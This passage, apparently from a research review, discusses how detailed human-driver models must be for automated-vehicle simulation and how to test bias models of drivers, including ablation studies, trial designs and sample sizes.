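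How detailed a model of following another car must be depends on its use. If simulated cars only have to seem human to a driver behind them, typical speeds and distances might be enough. But an automated car that relied on a model whose drivers never react late or brake too hard would not leave enough room for real ones. Even then, Markkula and Dogar doubt that the model needs a detailed account of attention. It may be enough to include late reactions and hard braking at realistic frequencies.

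Modelling merging requires much more, because the simulated drivers would have to keep consistent goals, show their intentions through indicators and lane position, and respond to other drivers' signals according to local customs. They would also need human shortcomings. Markkula and Dogar present this list as a hypothesis, because nobody has yet measured which of these features matters most.

They warn that a model learned from data doesn't reveal which aspects of behaviour are important, though they don't object to such models. Until researchers know which aspects are important, they can't tell whether a model is good enough. A network could match recorded paths closely on average and still never produce the late reaction that causes a crash. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that a simulated human's realism did not consistently predict how well a robot trained with it would perform.

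Markkula and Dogar propose removing one feature of the human model at a time to see how the outcome changes. In simulation, this can rank only the features already in the model. If the simulated drivers never forget a motorcycle, removing features cannot show that forgetting matters. Markkula and Dogar therefore also want tests in which people interact with robots or virtual humans that the models control.

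### Testing whether a bias model improves safety

A convincing test would put real people in traffic with three versions of the same car. One would use the bias model, one would use an ordinary Boltzmann model with β fitted to the same data, and one would simply leave larger gaps. If the third prevented as many crashes as the first with the same delay, the bias model would be unnecessary. The researchers would have to count near misses, false alarms and delays as well as crashes, because a car could avoid crashes by never merging, which would make it useless.

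Most studies with real drivers and pedestrians have tested only prediction. Zgonnikov, Markkula, Sun and their colleagues recorded people first and applied the models to the recordings afterwards, so nobody received a warning or met a car that used the model. The cup-stacking study and Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander test used their models while people were taking part, but neither shows what would happen beside a moving car.

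The number of encounters needed to test a bias model is a serious obstacle. If a model cut dangerous failures from 1 in 1,000 merges to 1 in 2,000, researchers would need about 47,000 merges with each version of the car to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. Staged emergencies require far fewer encounters. When the car ahead braked hard in Huang and colleagues' simulator, 18 of 58 drivers crashed, and detecting a halving of that crash rate would take roughly 110 drivers per version.

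The takeover experiment would be a good place to start, because more than a quarter of its takeovers ended in a collision. Sun and colleagues could give some drivers live warnings and others the same number of warnings at random moments, then compare how many drivers in each group crash.
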